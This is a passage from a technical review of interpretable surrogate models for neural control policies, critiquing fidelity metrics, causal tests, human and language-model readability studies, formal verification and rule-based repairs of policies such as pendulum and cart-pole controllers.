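
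Agreement can also be high for trivial reasons. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, fitted surrogates to neural policies for two Atari games and a lunar lander. In both Atari games, one of the policies took the same action in every recorded state, so every surrogate matched it perfectly. A fairer score subtracts the agreement F₀ that one could get by always naming the most common action:

(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

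For Dmitruka and Freivalds' power-grid tree, F was 78.3% and F₀ was probably at least 68%, so the corrected score is at most about a third.

### When the agent is under attack

Agreement can fall much lower when the policy's circumstances change. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a policy as a graph. Each node is a group of similar states, and the arrows show the actions and how likely they are. The agents in the main experiment steered to a goal past obstacles. Each agent's results are averages over five graphs and about 2,000 time steps.

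| Agent | Action agreement |
|---|---|
| Original agent, no attack | 63.4% |
| Original agent, 50% attack | 42.8% |
| With a separate safety policy (AdvExRL) | 34.25% |
| With a separate safety policy (RRL-MF) | 31.7% |
| Trained for task and safety together (SQRL) | 32.4% |

In the attack, an adversarial policy replaced some of the agent's actions in high-risk states. The attacked agent had its own graphs, separate from those made for normal conditions, so the drop from 63.4% to 42.8% suggests that a mixture of the agent's actions and the attacker's is harder to summarize than the agent's actions alone.

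The two agents with a separate safety policy are also mixtures, because the safety policy takes over when the estimated risk passes a threshold. Grouping states by similarity may not recover that condition. However, SQRL has no separate safety policy and its graphs did just as badly, so switching can't fully explain the poor results.

The graphs also include risk estimates, which can be wrong even when the actions are right. According to the paper's introduction, the error in these estimates is below 33.5%, but that is true only for AdvExRL, at 33.2%. The error for the other four agents is between 43% and 63%.

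### Similar agreement, very different results

ORCAID and Cubist had the same average action error on the double pendulum but very different returns. The gap can be much larger when the actions are discrete. In 2023, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, fitted several kinds of surrogate to networks that command units in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their method judges each new surrogate by its return minus a penalty,

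η · (π(a|s) − π̃(a|s))²,

where π and π̃ are the probabilities that the original and the surrogate give to an action and η sets the weight of fidelity. The table shows the results for a battle with eight marines on each side. Each figure is an average over ten training sessions with 20 test games each.

| Surrogate | Agreement | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| DAgger tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
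| Tree with fidelity penalty | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbours with fidelity penalty | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine with fidelity penalty | 76.9% | 78.8% |

Agreement varies by less than three percentage points, while the share of games won ranges from almost none to nearly four-fifths. About a quarter of the decisions differ in every case, and the result depends on which ones, because a marine that fails to shoot can lose the battle, while stepping left instead of right may not matter.

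Agreement rates are not comparable between tasks either. In a smaller battle with three marines on each side, the VIPER tree agreed with the network in only 66.0% of states but won 77.8% of its games.

More recent work has found the same mismatch in both directions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) describes surrogates trained on states near the boundaries between actions. Qian and Zhao scored how much each of 16 features contributed to the policy's choice, then grouped states with similar scores and picked a state between each pair of groups. For the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man, this produced 36 training states, which they labelled with the original policy's actions.

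One of their surrogates for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with the original in 82.9% of states but performed poorly. Another, for Road Runner, agreed in only 54.7% but slightly outperformed the original.

In the ReShap experiments, Qian and colleagues trained surrogates on all the states the policies visited in 1,000 runs. For one lunar lander policy, a decision tree matched the policy's action in 78.0% of states and achieved 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which gives each action a linear score, matched the policy less often, in 73.0% of states, but achieved 198.4% of its return.

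Fidelity should be the primary measure of an explanation, and return a secondary one. Qian and colleagues conclude the reverse, which suits a surrogate meant to run as a controller. But someone who reads the rules of a surrogate that earns twice the original network's return will expect better landings than the network delivers.

The ratio of returns is also hard to interpret when returns can be negative. Another surrogate for the same policy earned −1,471% of its return. Even with positive returns, the ratio depends on an arbitrary zero. If the original earns 10 and the surrogate 20, the ratio is 200%. Adding one point per step over 100 steps changes the returns to 110 and 120 and the ratio to 109%, although neither policy has changed. Using the return of a random policy as the zero avoids this problem:

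(surrogate's return − random return) / (original's return − random return).

### Whether the policy uses the variables in the rules

A surrogate can match the original policy in every recorded state and still be wrong about which inputs determine the policy's actions. Suppose the object on the rail has two position sensors, x and y, which give the same reading when both work. The original policy uses y, but the surrogate uses x, with a = clip(−2x, −1, 1). The actions, returns and paths are identical. If sensor x then sticks at 0.3, the surrogate predicts a constant push to the left, while the original continues to control the object correctly.

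No amount of ordinary recording can distinguish the two. That requires changing x while holding y fixed and observing the original policy's action. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem in their StarCraft study. They note that two systems are equivalent only if both their processes and their outcomes match, and that their method assumes the processes match if the outcomes do.

Sieusahai and Guzdial tested their Atari surrogates in this way. Their procedure was as follows:

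1. Take a recorded state and rank the objects on the screen by how much they influence the surrogate's choice of action.
2. Select the top 10% of these objects and replace their positions and velocities with values from other recorded states.
3. Try up to 800 such replacements and keep the one that most reduces the surrogate's confidence in its original choice. The original policy plays no part in this search.
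4. Show the altered state to the original policy and record whether its action changes.

They did this for 200 states per game. On average, the original policy changed its action in 72% of cases. The rate was 94.6% in Ms. Pac-Man but only 40.6% in Asterix, even though the Asterix tree agreed with the policy in 95.7% of recorded states. In Boxing, the tree agreed in only 74.1% of states, yet the policy changed its action in 86.0% of cases. High agreement therefore did not reliably indicate that the surrogate had found the right objects.

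The 72% is hard to interpret because Sieusahai and Guzdial report no control. Some policies may change their action after almost any change to the screen. To rule this out, one would replace the same number of low-ranked objects and check that the action changes much less often. Sieusahai and Guzdial also count any change of action, whether or not the new action is the one the surrogate predicts. The replacements may also create scenes that never occur in the game, where the policy's response is a poor guide to its normal play.

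They also tested a different model from the one that explains the policy. The search used an ensemble of 100 trees because a single tree offered too few replacements to try. They argue that this made little difference, since a single tree predicted the actions about as well. But models that predict equally well can use different variables, which is the problem the test is meant to detect.

Rules with modes allow a stricter test, because they predict where the policy's response changes and by how much. On the rail, the two-piece surrogate switches at x = 0, and its output goes from 0.26 at x = −0.01 to −0.26 at x = 0.01. The original's output goes only from 0.02 to −0.02, and its slope is −2 on both sides, so the switching condition fails the test. A condition at x = 0.5 would pass, because the original's slope changes there from −2 to 0. With several variables, one can move each variable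 across its threshold while holding the others fixed. This is useful for checking boundaries that the recordings don't determine well.

Al-Tamari and Kadour's pendulum tree would need such a test too. It bases its decisions on pole urgency because they supplied it as an input. The network may combine angle and angular velocity in a similar way, but the tree's success is not evidence that the network does.

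### Do modes exist inside the network?

A stronger claim is that the network itself works by selecting a mode and then applying that mode's controller. The rules can be exactly right about the network's actions without this being true. The small rail network is

a = 1 − h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = relu(2x + 1) and h₂ = relu(2x − 1).

At x = 0.25, in the middle mode, h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0 and the action is −0.5. At x = 0.75, in the right-hand mode, h₁ is 2.5, h₂ is 0.5 and the action is −1. The unit h₂ is on only in the right-hand mode, so it looks like the network stores the mode in h₂.

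We can test whether h₂ selects the controller by keeping the input at 0.25 and setting h₂ to 0.5, its value in the right-hand mode. If it did, the action would become −1. Instead, the action becomes 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0, because the network adds two contributions rather than selecting a controller. The three modes therefore describe the network's function exactly without describing how the network computes it.

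In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) looked for such structure in small networks trained for control. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its response from the state of the system. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "the angle is negative and the velocity is positive", which they treated as a possible strategy.

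They then measured whether each strategy has a neuron of its own. For each path, they took the neuron with the most information about whether the system is on that path, subtracted the information in the next-best neuron, and divided by the maximum possible information. They also corrected for overlap between paths. The score is 1 if one neuron identifies the path perfectly and no other neuron carries any information about it, and 0 if the top two neurons are equally informative.

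Four common types of network had average scores between 0.23 and 0.31 on a pendulum task and between 0.15 and 0.19 on walking tasks. Information about a typical strategy was therefore spread over several neurons, even in networks small enough to inspect neuron by neuron.

These scores can't establish whether modes exist, because the strategies come from trees fitted to the neurons, and a tree will divide up any response that varies with the state. If a neuron computes tanh(2x), a tree with constant leaves approximates that smooth curve with steps and lists one path per step, although the curve itself has no steps. Wang and colleagues therefore call the paths "pseudo-ground-truth factors". The scores also measure association, so they don't show whether the network uses a strategy. To test that, one would have to set the relevant neurons to the values they have in another mode, as in the rail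 example, and check whether the action follows the other mode's controller.

REALM (2026) also tries to extract regimes from inside a network, but it doesn't settle the question either, because a rather different division of the data predicted house prices about as well.

There is good evidence so far that a few modes can describe what some neural policies do, but little evidence that the networks contain those modes. A policy built as a hard mixture of experts does contain its modes, because the program that runs it picks an expert and applies that expert's formula.

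### Rudin's argument against surrogates

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) objects to surrogates in general in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Applied to control policies, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a surrogate always agreed with the original policy, one could run the surrogate and discard the original.
2. People keep the original, so the surrogate must disagree with it somewhere.
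3. Users do not know where it disagrees.
4. They therefore cannot trust the explanation in any particular case, and for important decisions they should use a readable model from the start.

The first step is mostly right, but a surrogate may need information that is unavailable in operation. Wang and colleagues' trees, for example, take the true state of the system as input, while the robot may have only camera images. An inspector may also need to explain a policy that someone else runs and that the inspector cannot replace.

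The second step does not strictly follow from the first. Three modes describe the rail policy exactly, but an operator could still keep the network because it has already passed its safety tests. But the conclusion is nearly always true for policies of practical size, since every surrogate in the experiments above disagreed with its original somewhere, except when the original always took the same action.

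The third step is currently the weakest. While the original policy is running, a computer can evaluate both policies at every time step and show the explanation only when their actions match. But with 78% agreement, this check leaves users without an explanation in about a fifth of states, which may include the emergencies. It also doesn't help someone who reads the rules to find out what the policy would do in a state that hasn't occurred yet, which is one of the main reasons to want rules. Nor does it detect a surrogate that chooses the same action as the original for different reasons.

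### Bounding or mapping the disagreement

For states that haven't occurred yet, one can try to put an upper bound on how often or how badly the two policies disagree. If a random sample of N states contains no disagreements, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/N)^N is about 0.05. Finding no disagreements in 3,000 states is therefore still consistent with a rate of about 0.1%, or one disagreement in a typical run of 1,000 steps, and one may be enough to drop the pole. The calculation assumes independent states, so neighbouring steps of the same run provide much less evidence. It also applies only to the conditions in which the sample was taken.

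A limit on the largest error is more useful than a limit on the average, because it can carry over to behaviour over time. On the rail, suppose the surrogate's action is never more than ε from the original's. Within half a unit of the target, the next position then satisfies

|x′| ≤ 0.6|x| + 0.2ε,

so in the long run the object stays within 0.2ε/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5ε of the target. For the two-piece surrogate, ε is 0.25 and the guaranteed distance is 0.125. The actual oscillation is much smaller, at 0.028, but the guarantee holds without running the surrogate at all. To guarantee a distance of 0.01, one would need an ε of 0.02.

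This reasoning requires a model of the system, an original policy that reliably pulls the system towards the target, and the value of ε. If both policies are piecewise affine, their difference is affine wherever a region of one overlaps a region of the other, so the largest error is at a corner of some overlap. On the rail, this means checking only five positions. For a network with two layers of 64 units, the number of regions may be far too large to list, and verification tools that avoid listing them can still be slow.

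Another option is to map the disagreements, for example with a second tree that predicts where the surrogate is wrong. This would directly address Rudin's third step, but the map is also fitted to a sample, so it can miss the same rare states as the surrogate.

### Running the surrogate, or training a readable policy

Deploying the surrogate removes the problem, since the rules are then the policy. Bastani and colleagues extracted their trees for this purpose. But evidence about the network no longer applies, so the operator has to test the surrogate's return, stability and wear on the hardware from the beginning. The pendulum tree would pass the return test but might fail the wear test.

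Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter to reduce the chattering. The filter would be part of the policy, so the explanation would have to include it. The filter also may not remove the oscillation. Averaging the two-piece surrogate's action on the rail with its previous action can make the object settle into a cycle of four steps instead of two. The force reverses half as often, but the object still moves between 0.028 and −0.028.

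Rudin recommends training a readable model from the start, and she disputes that this generally reduces accuracy. In control, the evidence varies by task. The trees that Paleja and colleagues trained directly performed as well as neural networks, but SMoSE's linear experts performed far worse than a large network on the half-cheetah task. When a readable policy performs as well as a network, Rudin's argument is persuasive, because a surrogate adds a source of error and brings no benefit. If the readable policy performs much worse, an operator has to choose between losing performance and accepting an explanation that is only approximately true, and needs to know which of the four claims has been tested.

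## Whether people can read, check and repair with these models

To be useful, readable rules should let a person predict the next action in a given state, work out which change in the state would cause a switch to another mode, and find a fault before it does damage.

One surrogate by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues is small enough to try this on paper. It imitates a neural policy that swings up a pendulum and balances it. The state has three variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1: the height x of the tip, its sideways position y, and the angular velocity ω. The rules use three conditions:

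- A: 0.24y + 0.97ω ≥ 0.60
- B: 0.19x + 0.41y + 0.89ω ≥ 0.87
- C: −0.30x + 0.39y + 0.87ω ≥ 0.33

| When | Torque |
|---|---|
| A and B hold | −4.94x − 4.66y + 6.07 |
| A holds, B does not | −1.11x − 1.04y − 1.41ω + 3.47 |
| C holds, A does not | 2.54x − 1.05y − 1.55 |
| Neither A nor C holds | 2.74x + 3.20y − 2.80 |

Suppose the scaling covers the full range of each variable and the motor's torque limits are −2 and 2, as in the standard version of this task. A pendulum hanging straight down then has x = 0 and y = 0.5, and ω = 0.5 means that it is not moving. At ω = 0.55, A holds and B does not. The formula gives 2.17, so the motor applies its limit of 2. To find the nearest switch, a reader solves 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.97ω = 0.60 and gets ω = 0.495. Just below that value the third rule acts, and its torque of −2.08 is also beyond the limit. At the bottom, the surrogate therefore applies the maximum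 torque in whichever direction the pendulum is already moving, which builds up its swing.

The same arithmetic shows a fault in the surrogate. An upright, motionless pendulum has x = 1, y = 0.5 and ω = 0.5, and it needs no torque. A and C are too close to their thresholds there to tell from the rounded coefficients which rule acts. But B is clearly false, and the other three rules give torques of 1.1, 0.5 and 1.5, so whichever one acts, the surrogate pushes the pendulum off balance. Once ω reaches 0.53, B holds and the torque jumps to −1.2, so the pendulum probably shakes around the upright position. Checking whether the network does the same requires looking at its own actions.

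Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also built a tool that does this arithmetic. The user sets the robot's positions and speeds with sliders, and the screen shows the robot's posture, the active region, the formula and the resulting action. They intend it for questions such as how far a variable has to move before the active region changes.

### Counting leaves, parameters and active variables

Most papers do not test readers. They count something in the model, and the counts can disagree. Paleja and colleagues rank their trees with linear leaves by how many variables each leaf uses, and treat fewer as more readable. On the inverted pendulum, which has four state variables, four versions of the tree all reached the maximum score:

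| Variables per leaf | Leaves | Parameters | Tests before a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 45 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 29 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 17 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 13 | 1 |

The first tree uses the fewest variables per leaf but has the most leaves and parameters, so whether it ranks as the most or least readable depends on the measure. The third tree has more parameters than the fourth even though its leaves use fewer variables, apparently because the parameter count includes a label for each selected variable.

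The right count depends on the task. To predict one action, a reader makes the tests on one path and does one multiplication per active variable. This takes four steps for each of the first three trees and five for the last, so the trees differ little on this task. To describe the whole policy, the reader has to understand eight formulas for the first tree and two for the last.

Oblique splits save nodes but make it harder to say what would switch the mode. A single-variable test on ω has one fixed threshold, but in condition B of the pendulum rules, the threshold on ω moves between about 0.39 and 0.89 depending on the pendulum's angle. The plain tree that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues print for the same task has no oblique splits, but it runs to more than 200 lines. Predicting one action is easier from the tree than from the four rules because it takes only a few comparisons and no arithmetic.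 However, a reader would have to compare dozens of the tree's leaves to notice that the controller builds up the pendulum's swing.

Kohler and colleagues (2025) look for a measure that needs no human subjects in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They turn different kinds of policies into programs so that a computer can compare how long they are or how much computation each action takes. Such a measure is a reasonable substitute for the effort of working out an action by hand, but it is much less informative about whether a reader would notice the fault at the upright position, because the pendulum rules would have the same length and running time without the fault.

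### People tracing a printed tree

Qian and Zhao tested 30 people with some training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues later tested 50 people in much the same way. In both studies, participants saw states from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree fitted to a neural policy, and answered four questions about which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded the share of correct answers and the time taken, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on it at all) to 5 (would fully rely on it).

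One of the questions in the later study gives feature 12 as 6,892.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 2 as 6,187.5. The tree in the earlier paper handles this state as follows:

1. Feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is at most 2,304.7, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is at most 6,694.6, so go left and choose action 7.

Anyone who can compare two numbers can answer this correctly without knowing what Ms. Pac-Man is. The features are outputs of an image-processing network and have no stated meaning, as both papers acknowledge. A correct answer shows that the participant can follow the tree, but not that they understand why the agent moves as it does or could predict its next move from the screen.

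The later study has a more basic problem, because its questions do not fit the tree that its paper says they refer to. That tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give no value for feature 13, so nobody could take the first step. The questions were probably carried over from the earlier tree, which tests exactly the three features they mention. Participants either had questions that they could not answer from the tree, or were reading a surrogate from a different paper.

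Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to a depth of three but measured return and fidelity with the full trees. A reader who traces a printed tree correctly may therefore get a different action from the one the full tree gives.

Qian and Zhao's tracing task used one game and one tree, with no second kind of model for comparison, so it can't support their conclusion that the method substantially improves human understanding of the agent. The trust ratings have a similar weakness. Trust is useful when people trust good models more than bad ones, and measuring that requires showing some participants a bad tree.

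Qian and colleagues also asked a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, to turn the path through a tree into a reason that makes sense in the game. For one state, the answer only restated the path in words, saying that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. The result is better for their lunar lander, whose variables have physical meanings. One path tests in turn whether the lander is falling, whether it is turning past a small threshold, and whether it is falling faster than a second limit, then fires the main engine. A reader can compare that decision with what they know about landing.

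Qian and colleagues' linear surrogate for the lander is just as easy to follow but makes far less sense. It computes one number and rounds it to an action number, where 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. So in a state halfway between needing the left engine and needing the right one, it fires the main engine. They call this use of linear regression ill-posed.

A harder test would be to plant a fault in a tree, such as a leaf that steers the agent towards a ghost, and count how many readers find it. The tree would need to use features that people can recognize.

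### Six language models as judges

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left a survey of human readers for future work and used six language models as judges instead. They gave each judge a description of the task, an ORCAID model labelled Model A, and a competing surrogate labelled Model B. They instructed it to act as an expert in control and score both models from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, with written descriptions of what scores of 1, 3 and 5 meant. The questions included whether a person could trace a decision in a few intuitive steps, whether the regions match physical regimes, and how easily someone could diagnose a failure. After scoring both models, each judge named a winner.

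On Mountain Car, the ORCAID model averaged 4.3 and the plain decision tree 2.1. All six judges preferred ORCAID on this task and on six of the other eight. On the hopper and the half-cheetah, the judges split evenly, and the plain tree averaged higher, with 2.8 against 2.6 on the hopper and 3.0 against 2.6 on the half-cheetah.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues respond that the two half-cheetah models are not comparable, because the plain tree performs much worse. But they withheld all performance figures from the judges, so the performance gap can't explain the scores. Size can't explain them either, since the plain tree is nearly twice as large by ORCAID's own measure.

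The judges may also have scored the two models against each other rather than by the written descriptions. On the half-cheetah, ORCAID averaged 2.6 when judged beside the plain tree and 3.5 beside Cubist's rules, though it was presumably the same model both times. Several of the 15 questions are also directly about whether there are too many regions or parameters, so part of the score repeats the size count.

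More worryingly, a judge can miss a serious fault. One wrote "Its global policy is coherent and robust" about a pendulum model that has the same depth as the four rules above and is probably the same model. Calculating the torque at the upright position takes a few lines of arithmetic and shows that those rules cannot hold the pendulum still. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether the judges agree with people. The scores are better evidence of which model looks tidier than of which one a reader could use.

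### Checking a property in every state

A reader tries one state at a time, whereas a solver can cover infinitely many at once. This works for small trees because each leaf involves only linear inequalities:

1. Write the requirement as an inequality and reverse it, so that it describes a violation.
2. For each leaf, collect the conditions on its path, the formula for its action, and the violation.
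3. Ask the solver whether any state satisfies all of them together. If no leaf has such a state, the requirement is proved. If one does, the solver returns the state as a counterexample.

The pendulum rules are short enough to do this by hand. In every state where x, y and ω are each within 0.01 of their upright, motionless values, the left side of condition B is at most 0.853, so B never holds. The other three rules give torques of at least 1.11, 0.43 and 1.48 in these states. The surrogate therefore always pushes with a torque of at least 0.43 there, so the fault is not limited to a single point.

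A hard mixture of experts reduces to linear inequalities in the same way. With a linear gate, the conditions are the comparisons between the chosen expert's score and each of the other scores. If the chosen expert is a tree, the conditions also include the tests on its path. A soft mixture doesn't reduce this way, because its weights contain exponentials and multiply the experts' actions. Vasic and colleagues introduced MoËTh, the hard version of their mixture, partly so that each decision would break down into rules that a solver can handle.

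Their one-line cart-pole policy makes a convenient example. It pushes right when

2.18 · (position) + 7.22 · (velocity) + 20.64 · (angle) + 25.33 · (angular velocity) > −1.

Suppose an engineer requires the policy to push right whenever the pole leans right by at least 0.1 radians and isn't swinging back. If the cart is within one unit of the centre and not moving left, the lowest possible score is −2.18 + 2.06 = −0.12, so the policy meets the requirement. If the cart stands still at −2.4, near the left end of the track, the score can fall to −3.17, which makes the policy push left. This may help, because it tips the pole further towards the centre and the cart can then follow it back. So a person has to decide whether the policy or the requirement is wrong.

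Requirements about behaviour over time are much harder to check, because the check needs a model of the system and has to allow for switches between leaves. Four rules over ten time steps give 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or about a million, although a solver can usually discard most of them early. The same method applies in principle to a ReLU network, but these networks usually have far too many linear regions to check one by one.

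Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their VIPER trees keeps the cart-pole stable. They also checked Pong trees in two ways, one of which revealed the oscillating paddle in the toy version.

That counterexample was true only of the tree, and a proof about a surrogate is limited in the same way. If a solver shows that the surrogate never misses the ball, the network may still miss it in a state where the two disagree. The proof applies to the running system if the tree controls it. Otherwise, one also needs a proven limit on how much the two disagree. For instance, if the pendulum network's torque is never more than 0.2 from the surrogate's, it must be at least 0.23 throughout the small region around the upright position. Proving such a limit requires analysing the network, which the surrogate was meant to avoid.

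### Overriding a network with mirrored rules

A surrogate that is too crude to replace a network can still help improve it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues take a rule from the surrogate, reverse the sign of one or more variables in its condition, and keep its controller. The new rule overrides the network wherever the new condition holds. If the return rises, the network was making poor choices in those states.

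In the more detailed of their two sets of experiments, they tried 25 random changes for each setting and ran the network for 500 episodes with each change. They compared the returns with those from 1,500 episodes of the unaltered network, using a statistical test that corrects for the number of changes tried.

In the main comparison, mirrored rules from ORCAID improved the hopper network in 92% of trials, and rules from plain trees improved it in 89%. On the half-cheetah, plain trees did slightly better, with improvements in 19% of trials against ORCAID's 14%. On the inverted double pendulum, ORCAID's rules helped in 38% of trials, and rules from the other three methods helped in none. ORCAID's best gains were small, at 5.0% of the return on the double pendulum and 2.9% on the half-cheetah.

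ORCAID's lead on the double pendulum depends on the size of the models. The comparison used one size per method, and a large model has regions so small that overriding one has little effect. When smaller models were also allowed, changing one variable in one rule at a time produced an improvement in 83% of runs with Cubist and 50% with ORCAID. A surrogate that imitates the network closely is therefore not always the best one for finding weaknesses. On the hopper, ORCAID models with only two regions were often enough.

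The reversal is based on symmetry. A swimming robot should do as well bending one way as the other, so a rule that works on one side should have a counterpart on the other. But the method doesn't produce an exact mirror image. In the swimmer example, the original condition contains 0.7 times the angle of the second joint and has a threshold of 0.4, and the mirrored condition changes 0.7 to −0.7 but keeps the threshold. If the angle runs from 0 to 1, as in ORCAID's definitions, its mirror image is one minus the angle, so the threshold should be −0.3. The method also leaves the controller unchanged, although a reflected body needs reflected torques.

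An override that raises the return still reveals a weakness in the policy, because the experiment measures the return directly. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suspect that the weakness arose because the swimmer network had not fully learned the symmetry, but the rule isn't a true reflection, so it can't establish this.

They suggest either leaving a successful rule in place as a permanent override or using it to generate examples and retraining the network on them. The override gives the operator a readable rule for part of the state space. Retraining changes the network everywhere, so its surrogate and any earlier tests are out of date.

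### Editing the rules directly

If the readable rules are themselves the policy, a person can change them without any training. To repair the pendulum surrogate, an engineer could put one rule ahead of the others:

If x ≥ 0.99, then torque = −20(y − 0.5) − 32(ω − 0.5).

This gives no torque when the pendulum is upright and still, and with the standard task's physics it pulls a slow, slightly tilted pendulum back. It leaves the action unchanged wherever x is below 0.99, but the pendulum may now leave the top at a different speed and so behave differently there too. The engineer therefore has to run the whole controller again.

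Some edits change only one number. In the parking policy by Inala and colleagues, moving the threshold on the car's sideways position from −1.13 to about −1.63 would probably be enough to allow for a car in front parked half a metre further out.

The form of the model determines how many states an edit affects. Changing one leaf of a tree affects only the states that reach it. In a mixture with eight experts and a linear router, raising one expert's score moves its boundary with every neighbouring expert, so that expert may start to act in states the engineer hadn't considered. When rules are merged, one formula can serve several separate parts of the state space, so a correction meant for one part also changes the others.
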